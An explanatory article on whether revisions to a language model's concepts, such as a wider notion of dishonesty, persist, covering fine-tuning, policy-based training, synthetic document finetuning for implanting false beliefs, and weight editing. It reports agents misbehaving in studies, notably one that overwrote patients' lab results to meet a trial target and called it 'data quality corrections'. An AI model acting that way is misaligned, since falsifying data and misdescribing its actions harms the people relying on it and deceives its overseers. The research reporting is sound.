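# Whether fine-tuned revisions to a language model's concepts persist when context changes

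## What does it mean to revise a language model's concept?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of human writing and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The weights come to reflect how people use words such as "harm", "fair" and "honest", including how inconsistently they use them. In fine-tuning, which comes later, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use, but the context changes. The context is everything the model reads before it answers: instructions, the earlier conversation, documents fetched by a search, and the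 task itself.

Revising a language model's concept means deliberately changing how the model applies it. A model learns the common use of a word in pretraining, but a developer may want it to use the word differently. For example, a company might want its assistant to meet a stricter standard of honesty than people apply to each other. The developer can state the new definition in the prompt, fine-tune the model on material that uses it, or alter chosen weights directly. Any of these may work in the setting where the developer tried it and fail in another. Persistence is the degree to which the revision carries over to other settings.

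In a modest sense, a language model's "concept" can mean whatever the model uses to sort cases under a word, as seen in which cases it includes, how it defines the word and what it infers from it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines a concept as a "compact, reusable piece of knowledge" that constrains what counts as a valid instance across many contexts, which covers rules and categories but not one-off facts. Much of the experimental work on revising models concerns facts, which are narrower than concepts. A model learning a false location for the Eiffel Tower needs to change one association, while a model learning a new notion of dishonesty needs to apply it in conversations that nobody specified in advance.

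### Sharing a word without sharing a concept

An image classifier once learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) use this case to argue that people and machines can share a word without sharing the concept, and that developers need to align concepts before trying to align values. They support this with W. V. O. Quine's "gavagai" problem, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a momentary stage of one, and all the behaviour the linguist can observe fits each reading. Quine concluded that usage never fully settles meaning.

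Taken in its strongest form, this argument is too broad to help a developer, because it applies to two people as well. Rane and colleagues answer that people can rely on shared experience, so they understand each other well enough even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. They argue that nobody can yet assume that much about an AI system. They also say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning in which people rank a model's outputs, acts on behaviour, and that researchers do not know exactly how the resulting changes affect the model's concepts.

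The wolf case does have a cheap test, though. Show the classifier a wolf on a lawn.

### A wider notion of dishonesty

Suppose a developer wants "dishonest" to cover statements that are true but misleading, and the model's existing concept covers only false ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), which models honesty in formal logic, counts a speaker as dishonest when they do not believe what they assert. Neither definition covers a speaker who misleads with a statement they believe.

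Two large developers have published wider notions of dishonesty in their model specs, which set out how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), written for Anthropic's Claude models, rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implication. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to avoid, by default, both "lying by commission" and "lying by omission", the second of which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

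In this example, a statement is dishonest under the old definition if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it. Under the new definition, a statement is dishonest if the speaker wants it to leave the listener with a false belief, even if the statement is true. Suppose a man is selling a car that he knows was in a crash under its previous owner.

| Case | What the seller says | Old definition | New definition | Diagnostic? |
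|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | Asked whether the car has ever crashed: "No, never." | Dishonest | Dishonest | No |
| Misleading truth | Asked the same: "I've driven it two years without a scratch," which is true. | Not dishonest | Dishonest | Yes |
| Polite fiction | Shown the buyer's home-made seat covers, which he finds hideous: "They're lovely." | Dishonest | Dishonest | No |
| Role-play | On stage that evening, playing a crook: "This car has never crashed." | Not dishonest | Not dishonest | No |

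A diagnostic case is one that the old and new definitions classify differently. Here, only the misleading truth is diagnostic. If a model calls the plain lie dishonest, a developer learns nothing about which definition it is using, because either would have produced that answer. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the answer's probability under the new definition to its probability under the old. For the plain lie, this ratio is close to 1. If a model using the new definition calls the misleading truth dishonest nine times in ten, and a model using the old one does so once in ten, the ratio is 9, so a single answer of "dishonest" multiplies the odds that the model is using the new definition by 9.

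Ordinary honesty tests can therefore miss a failed revision. If five questions in a hundred involve misleading truths and the rest resemble the other three cases, a model whose concept has not changed at all can still score 95%. The other three cases help detect a revision that has spread too far. For example, a model that starts calling the actor dishonest has learned a concept that is neither the original nor the intended one.

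Whether a case is diagnostic depends on both the old and the new definition. The polite fiction about the seat covers is uninformative here because the old definition, read literally, already counts it as a lie. But a model may have learned from human writing to excuse kind falsehoods, and Askell and Carlsmith note that many people think white lies are fine, while ruling them out for Claude. If a revision is meant to remove that excuse, the seat covers become a diagnostic case. Role-play remains exempt under both developers' broad notions of lying. OpenAI lets its model invent government statistics for a satirical article, reasoning that a user with no reasonable expectation of truth is not being lied to.

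### Definition, verdict, inference and action

A revision might change the definition the model gives, its judgments about which cases fit the concept, what it infers from those judgments, or how it acts. Any of these can change without the others, and a developer who has changed one may easily believe they have changed all four.

A model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can apply the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. They also classified roughly 27% of examples incorrectly, a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is random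 guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write one, and then correctly judged that its own lines did not rhyme.

The framework of Mancoridis and colleagues also explains why a few correct answers are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each possible example or definition valid or invalid. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a short set of questions, called a keystone, can rule out all the likely wrong functions. A model may misunderstand it in ways that people don't, and those questions may miss them. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, performance on further questions rose only modestly. A diagnostic case that separates the old definition from the new one has the same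 weakness, because the model may be using neither.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are not a guide to current systems, and nobody had revised the concepts in question. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues had already raised the general worry in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), which used several tasks to estimate how people and models organise concepts. The estimates for a single model agreed less across tasks than the human estimates did. A developer may therefore get different verdicts from different kinds of question.

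The inferences people draw from a label are easier to overlook than the label itself. When people call a seller dishonest for misleading a buyer with true statements, they usually also infer that he wronged the buyer, that he owes a correction and that his other claims deserve less trust. A revised model might label his remark dishonest and then advise the buyer that there is nothing to complain about, since every word was true. The revision would have changed the label without changing the inferences that make it useful. Developers sometimes separate a label from its usual consequences on purpose. In one example in OpenAI's model spec, a user probes for a confidential instruction with a yes-or-no question. The approved reply is a false "NO", which the document labels "a lie of commission". It treats lying as worse than refusing to answer but better than revealing confidential information.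 A model that followed this example would classify its own reply as a lie and still give it.

The gap matters most when a model acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act through tools, describes a "knowing–doing gap" between sound moral judgements and bad conduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measures it most directly. It tests 12 models on 40 office-like tasks in which acting honestly meant missing a performance target. In one task, Minimax-M2.7 had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients so that they passed the screen.

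Li and colleagues then showed each model the record of its own misconduct and asked it to judge what it had done. The models called 247 of the 298 runs unethical, with rates ranging from 61% to 96% by model. Claude Opus 4.7 had no such runs to judge, so the gap between recognising misconduct and avoiding it is not inevitable. Training on better definitions of misconduct would not obviously have helped the other models, since they could mostly recognise it when asked.

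It is less clear how far this shows models acting against their own judgement. The model was asked about misconduct in the judging prompt but not in the original task. In the clinical trial, it described its overwriting as "data quality corrections", so it may have misapplied the concept during the task and applied it correctly only later, when asked directly. Or it may have recognised the misconduct at the time and gone ahead anyway. A record of the behaviour and a later verdict are not enough to tell which happened. Both are problems for a developer, but the first is a failure of the concept to carry over to a new task, while the second is a failure of motivation.

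Fine-tuning could also improve a model's behaviour without changing its concept of honesty. A model trained never to write misleading car advertisements might still say, if asked, that such advertisements are honest. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives some evidence that training can change behaviour and concept separately. The method rewards a model for agreement between its stated rules and its responses to safety-relevant requests, and can train either one. Training the stated rules made them better predictors of what the model would refuse. Training the behaviour brought the responses closer to the rules without increasing needless refusals. So a change in honest behaviour is not by itself a change in the concept of honesty, and measuring one is not enough to show a change in the other.

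### Designing a concept and getting it into use

Philosophers faced a version of this problem before language models existed. Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, divides the deliberate reshaping of concepts into designing, evaluating and implementing them. Design means proposing a definition, a set of inferences or some paradigm cases, which he considers "not that hard". Implementation, the hardest part, requires using the word in the new way oneself, which he already calls nontrivial, and then getting other people to do so.

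A model spec can set out a well-designed concept, with precise wording and good examples, but the model may still not adopt it, because its use of the word comes from weights that pretraining shaped on other people's usage. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, and they warn that its behaviour may not always match the spec. A developer can retrain a model, unlike a community of English speakers, and can test how it uses a word in thousands of cases. This focus on use fits Chalmers's view that changing how a word is used achieves most of what matters in practice, whatever one thinks about its true meaning.

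He also identifies a choice that developers face, often without noticing it, between giving an old word a new meaning and coining a new word. An old word's strong associations cause confusion when its meaning shifts, but they are often the reason for keeping it. In his example, "civil union" could play some of the same roles as "marriage" for same-sex couples, but it lacked the legal and social force already attached to "marriage". A developer could likewise leave "dishonest" alone and teach the model a new label for misleading truths. The label would have no earlier meaning to compete with the new one, but it would also lack existing links to wrongdoing, distrust and the duty to correct oneself. Reusing "dishonest" keeps those links, along with the association between dishonesty and falsehood that the revision is meant to loosen.

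### Four ways the setting can change

That prior association may stay hidden while the model answers questions like the ones in its training. The simplest change of context is in the wording or the conversation. For example, a user might ask whether the seller was "straight" with the buyer, or argue over several turns that nobody can lie by telling the truth.

The task can also change. A model that labels the seller's remark correctly may also have to write his advertisement or negotiate for him. Li and colleagues found that a change of role can greatly affect a model's conduct even when the work barely changes. In two scenarios, models checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and reported the result. They committed misconduct in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. This large difference comes from one pair of scenarios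 with at most 24 runs each, and it concerns conduct rather than a revised concept.

Retrieved documents bring other people's definitions into the context. A search about used-car sales might fetch a page that treats only false statements as dishonest, which puts the old definition in the context of a model fine-tuned on the new one. Further training, by contrast, changes the weights. A developer who later fine-tunes the model to write livelier sales copy may weaken the broader concept of dishonesty without mentioning the word.

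## How is a new definition trained into a model?

A developer can train a broader concept of dishonesty into a model's weights in several ways. One is to fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant applies the new definition. Another is to have the model practise reasoning from a written policy that contains the definition. A third is to train it on thousands of documents about a world where people already use the word in the new way. These methods differ mostly in the training text. They share much of the underlying calculation, which explains a good deal of what goes wrong.

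### Example conversations

Suppose the man selling the crashed car asks an assistant for help. A buyer wants to know whether the car has ever crashed, and the seller would like a reply that doesn't lose him the sale. For demonstration fine-tuning, the developer supplies a good answer, in which the assistant drafts a reply that mentions the crash. The training program runs the model over this conversation one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and checks how much probability the model gave to each token of the answer. The loss for the whole answer is

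$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the seller's request, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.9 adds only 0.1. The program then calculates the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. After thousands of such conversations, the model writes answers like the samples.

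Nothing in the formula refers to honesty. The loss falls when the model predicts the sample answers better, whatever rule it uses to do so. A thousand answers about cars with hidden crashes fit the intended rule, that a statement meant to mislead is dishonest, but they fit "mention any crash when selling a car" and "tell buyers everything" equally well. A developer can eliminate some of these rival rules by adding diagnostic cases to the training data, which are conversations where the rules give different answers. Other rules will still fit every sample but differ from the intended rule in cases the samples don't cover. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

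Honesty is hard to teach by example because permitted and forbidden answers can look alike. Anthropic rules out misleading people through selective emphasis, yet it also discusses a user whose pet died of an illness that nobody caught in time. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell this user that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, which is also a choice of emphasis. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone why this emphasis is acceptable when misleading emphasis isn't.

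Samples that include reasons seem to work much better than samples without them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), though on conduct rather than on a revised definition. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated transcripts with an added instruction to take ethical considerations seriously, and deleted the instruction before training. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to explain its values.

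Examples of good behaviour can fit several rules, and an explanation can rule some of them out. Suppose the sample answer to the seller adds, "I left out your two years without a scratch, because the buyer would take it to mean the car had never crashed." This counts against the rule "mention any crash". The added instruction may have improved the transcripts in other ways, so the 3% can't be attributed to the reasons alone, but a second experiment also suggests that reasons help. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, then gave Claude the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and had it rewrite each answer. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time with the rewriting step and 19% without it.

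### Reasoning from a written policy

If the reasons matter, a developer can train the model on the definition itself. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this with the safety policies for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI argued that labelled examples force a model to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior", which takes a lot of data and leaves the model unreliable in borderline cases.

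The procedure starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but not trained in safety. The developer puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before a conversation. For the car seller, the policy might read: "A statement is dishonest if the speaker means it to create a false belief, even if the statement is true." The model reads the policy and the seller's request, then writes its reasoning and an answer. Good reasoning cites the policy, notes that "two years without a scratch" avoids the buyer's question, and concludes that the reply should disclose the crash. A second model, also given the policy, filters out bad answers.

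The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining request, reasoning and answer. The loss function is the same as before. But the reasoning refers to a policy that is no longer in the context, so the model has to learn some of the policy's content to predict the reasoning well.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers of its own, a grader with access to the policy scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One grader scores how well the answer complies with the policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

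$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a useless answer gets little even if it is safe. The table shows how this might work for replies to the buyer, using invented scores. The last column gives the reward from a grader that still uses the old definition and so does not count a true statement as a violation.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Compliance | Reward | Reward under the old definition |
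|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've driven it two years without a scratch." | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "I'd rather not discuss its history." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "It crashed before I bought it. It's been fine for two years since." | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the grader scores the misleading reply higher, reinforcement learning strengthens the concept that the developer set out to replace. This can happen even when the grader is given the policy, because the grader is usually a language model with its own prior associations, and a definition in its prompt is also a revision that might not hold. Kutasov and colleagues had a related problem when they selected their transcripts with a preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The results were worse than when they used a language model that only checked for misconduct. They suspected that the preference model was poor at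 recognising good behaviour in those dilemmas.

Yuan and colleagues also give their graders only the request and the final answer, so a model could get full marks for a correct reply that it reached by the wrong reasoning.

OpenAI has used this kind of training to revise a harm concept. Under its old policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the GPT-5 policy, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the old policy called for refusing a question about the most effective strategies of car thieves, while the new one allows a broad overview of commonly known methods. Yuan and colleagues found that the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and refusals more useful. But they compared whole training schemes, so it isn't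 clear how much the new definition contributed.

Yuan and colleagues also describe a problem with o3, which OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment. The model gave full details when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a request for the same details began more bluntly. They attribute this to the earlier focus on what the user seemed to intend. Whatever the cause, a model can reason about a written policy and still reach verdicts that depend on the phrasing of the request. OpenAI did report that o1 was far safer than GPT-4o, but o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of the policy text alone.

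### Documents about a world that uses the definition

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the developer generates a large collection of articles, reports and textbook passages written as if the new claim were true. The model is then trained on these documents as though they were more pretraining data, without any assistant responses. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a detailed recipe in *Believe It or Not* and used it to implant false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

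Researchers begin with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim being taught is true, with background, supporting evidence and likely consequences. For the new concept of dishonesty, it might describe a country where everyone calls a misleading truth dishonest. Schools teach it that way, courts order sellers to compensate buyers they have misled, and nobody accepts "but every word was true" as a defence. These consequences are meant to teach the model what follows from calling a statement dishonest.

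A language model then lists types of document that might exist in this world, such as court reports, advice columns and lesson plans. For each type it lists specific ideas, for example a column answering a woman whose brother sold her a car with a hidden history. It writes each document in full, then criticises and revises it. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, but a second did not strengthen it further.

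Training on these documents alone makes the model keep bringing up the new fact. For example, a model trained on false claims about a drug for motor neurone disease mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. A model might likewise warn about misleading truths in a pasta recipe. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and leave the tag out of the loss. The model learns that documents about the new fact follow the tag, but it doesn't learn to write the tag. Since users don't type the tag, the fact comes up less often where it doesn't belong. When Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss, the model's belief in the fact weakened on some tests.

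In their standard run, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages. This openly available model has 70 billion weights and had already been trained to act as an assistant. Writing the synthetic documents cost about $80 per fact.

Adjusting all 70 billion weights would be expensive, so they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025), a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns becomes

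$$W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ or $n$. A square matrix with 8,192 rows holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, which Slocum and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together hold about one million. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it can cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

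A revision made this way keeps the weights behind the old concept and adds $BA$ to counteract them, so subtracting $BA$ restores the old model exactly. The addition can be tiny. Slocum and colleagues implanted strong beliefs even at rank 1, although it took ten passes through the documents instead of one.

### What makes the documents work

To find out which document features matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents that contradicted the universe context in places, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise the documents with different aims. Making them consistent with the universe context helped substantially, as did stating the fact more directly. Making them realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed claims to well-known experts, invented experts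 or nobody.

So when a developer teaches a model the new concept of dishonesty, it matters more that an advice column applies the definition throughout than that it sounds real. A column that calls the brother dishonest in its second paragraph and "technically honest" in its fifth would be worse than one with a leftover placeholder.

Variety in the training documents also matters. Slocum and colleagues held the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. More variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the fact being taught, but it greatly improved the model's performance on tests of whether it used the fact in other reasoning. A developer who only asks the model to define "dishonest" could therefore mistakenly conclude that 40,000 paraphrases of one definition were enough.

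The number of documents needed depends on the model's existing beliefs. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but blatantly false facts needed more. The probability the original model gave to the false answer predicted how well the implanting worked, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. This is mildly encouraging for the dishonesty example, since many people already think misleading truths are dishonest. But these were all claims of fact, and Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test normative beliefs.

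Kutasov and colleagues have since used SDF to teach Claude models the contents of Anthropic's constitution. Their pipeline generates about a hundred types of document, splits them into several thousand subtypes, and has a fresh copy of Claude rewrite each draft. They found that training on documents taught the constitution better than training on the same material recast as questions and answers. The advantage was clear on factual recall and smaller on open-ended questions. They attribute this to models acquiring most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining and learning from conversations mainly how to use it. The document format may not be the only reason, because Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but worse when it covered only the assistant's.

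A model trained on documents about a value may learn that somebody else holds the value without adopting it, a risk that doesn't arise with a fact about cakes. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked their trained models "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and the answers differed even in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. A model could similarly learn that its developer calls true but misleading statements dishonest, yet keep using "dishonest" in the old way.

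### Training on rejections of the old definition

The results of *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training a model on text that describes an old definition and rejects it could strengthen that definition. This is a natural way to write about a revised concept. For example, a textbook passage might explain at length that a statement can be dishonest only if it is false, then add that this view is mistaken. Slocum and colleagues had earlier noticed that disclaimers at the start of a document did little to stop a model from believing the rest, and *Negation Neglect* studied the problem in detail.

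Researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python. For each claim they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end warning that the story was fabricated. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions. The share of answers that reflected belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards. Training on the same documents without warnings produced 92.4%, so the warnings reduced belief by only 3.8 percentage points.

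The model could interpret the warnings correctly, since belief was only 15.3% when Mayne and colleagues put the flagged documents in the prompt instead of training on them. After training, belief stayed high even when they had placed a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. It fell to 39.9% when the documents also gave the correct version of events, such as the name of the sprinter who won. Labelling a claim as fiction, or as only 3% likely, did not prevent belief either.

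Putting the negation inside the claim did work. After training on documents with sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", belief in the false claim was 0% for Sheeran and 7% for the other claim tested, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model generated denials of the Holloway claim in open conversation but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank after his name, because repeating the name and the word together had built an association between them despite the negation. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the loss, the figure fell to 1.6%.

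The effect also extends to behaviour. Mayne and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning that models should not respond like this. It misbehaved about as often as a model trained on the same conversations without warnings, although this was not true of some other models. The result seems to support the rule in Kutasov and colleagues' pipeline that documents may criticise the constitution but may not depict Claude breaking it.

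A model trained on documents that flag a story as false can still learn that the story is true. The training loss doesn't rule this out, because a model can predict the documents equally well by treating the story as true or as one that people tell and deny. Mayne and colleagues showed that both solutions exist by training a model on flagged documents claiming that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with 150 questions whose sample answers denied the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption and still predicted the documents as well as a model that believed in it. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief quickly returned. They conclude that models are biased towards representing claims as true, and that training drifts back to that solution unless something prevents it. The source of this bias remains unexplained.

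These experiments did not test replacing one definition with another, so training a model on passages that reject an old definition could work better or worse than their results suggest. Because a model already knows the old definition of dishonesty, a passage that spells it out would reinforce an existing association instead of creating one. But a passage that rejects the old definition usually also supplies the new one, which makes it more like the documents that gave the correct version of events, though even those left belief at 39.9%.

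### Editing the gradient

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) proposes changing what the model learns from the documents without changing the documents themselves. Goggles is a set of small neural networks, one for each part of the model that has a LoRA adapter. During training, each network takes the signals passing through its part of the model as input and calculates a correction $\hat{r}$, which is added to the ordinary gradient $g$ to give $g + \hat{r}$. The documents contain no warnings, and Goggles affects the finished model only through the weights learned during training.

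To teach Goggles which corrections to make, Penman fine-tunes a model on invented documents through Goggles and compares its answers with those of a teacher, which is the original model with a prompt explaining that the material is fictional. He then adjusts Goggles to bring the two sets of answers closer. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to unrelated questions from changing. Training took about 12 hours on 16 high-end processors, after which the same Goggles could work on documents it had never processed.

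Models that trained on flagged documents treated the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, against roughly 91% for models that trained through Goggles on the documents without flags. The rate with Goggles ranged from 76% for the invented dentist to 94% for Sheeran. Scores on general tests of knowledge and truthfulness did not measurably drop. The Goggles models also kept treating the claims as fictional through 656 training steps, whereas models trained with other approaches tend to drift back towards belief. However, Goggles was correcting every update from the planted documents during those steps, so this doesn't show what would happen if someone later trained the model without it.

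Penman tested Goggles only on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and only with LoRA. Goggles stops working if the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is lower than the rate used to prepare it. Each stance towards the documents needs its own preparation run. Penman did one for "this is fiction" and another for "Redwood Research planted this as a safety test". A developer who wanted the model to treat a definition as outdated would need a third, and nobody has shown that it would work.

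In-context distillation, a simpler method, did about as well on the two claims where Penman tried both. It trains the model on the documents while also pulling its answers to a set of questions towards the teacher's answers. The trained model resisted the Sheeran claim 95% of the time and the dentist claim 100% of the time. Every new subject needs new questions, which matters to someone with thousands of subjects but hardly matters to a developer revising one concept. Such a developer can also avoid much of the problem by writing documents that don't need a warning label, such as ones that say "A true statement can be dishonest".

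## Can a concept be edited directly in the weights or the vocabulary?

Fine-tuning a concept takes many examples or documents, and the developer doesn't choose how the weights change. Model editing is more direct. The developer finds the weights that hold an association, calculates a change that would replace it, and applies that change. Researchers developed the technique to edit facts. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

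### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores such a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They then scrambled the subject's name and restored the original activations one at a time to find which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer activation, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

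Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately, and little from attention, which moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues proposed that the module stores facts. Its first half turns the token into a list of numbers called a key, $k$. Its second half, a weight matrix $W$, turns the key into a value, $v = Wk$, which later layers use to produce the answer. To edit the fact, ROME changes $W$ so that the Space Needle's key produces a value that leads the model to answer "Paris".

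ROME gets the key $k_*$ by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the results. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely while keeping the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ records how the numbers in the model's keys vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The top of the fraction is the gap between the new value and the old one. When $\hat{W}$ multiplies $k_*$, the denominator cancels and the result is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the same gap multiplied by

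$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. A key with an overlap of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the change, and a key with no overlap gets none. The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but ROME calculates it from a formula.

On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to the edited prompt 99.8% of the time, but that prompt is easy. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that edits can weaken when the model is asked natural questions, answers in free form or is edited repeatedly.

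This scheme suits a landmark better than a concept such as dishonesty. The key corresponds to the subject's name, but a user who asks for help with a car advertisement may never write "dishonest". The search for $v_*$ is also designed to preserve the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is, which a new definition is supposed to change.

### New definitions, old members

Wang, Mao and colleagues tested whether editing methods could change a concept's definition in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024). Their dataset, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts from DBpedia, a public database that sorts things into a hierarchy of categories, and 8,767 instances of those concepts. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's, such as giving "military person" the definition of "jockey". The new definition comes from the same broad category in half of the tests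 and from a different one in the other half.

They scored each edit in several ways. Reliability is how accurately the model predicts the words of the new definition after "The definition of military person is". Generalization is the same accuracy on 20 rewordings of that prompt. Locality is how often the definitions of unrelated concepts stay the same. Concept Consistency uses GPT-4 to judge whether a definition the model writes freely is closer to the new meaning (1), the old one (−1) or neither (0).

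Instance Change tests how the model sorts cases. It asks, for example, whether Earle Wheeler, an American general, belongs to the category "military person", and subtracts the answer after the edit from the answer before it:

$$I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)$$

Here $t$ is the instance, $C$ and $C^*$ are the concept with its old and new definitions, and $\theta$ and $\theta_e$ are the weights before and after the edit. $I$ is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Wheeler is a diagnostic case because he is a military person under the old definition but not under the new one. A successful edit scores 1.

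Wang and colleagues tried four methods on four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and restored the original model after every edit. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, which spreads a similar calculated update over several layers, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and a prompt that simply stated the new definition. These are the results, in percent, for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with definitions from the same broad category:

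| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 |

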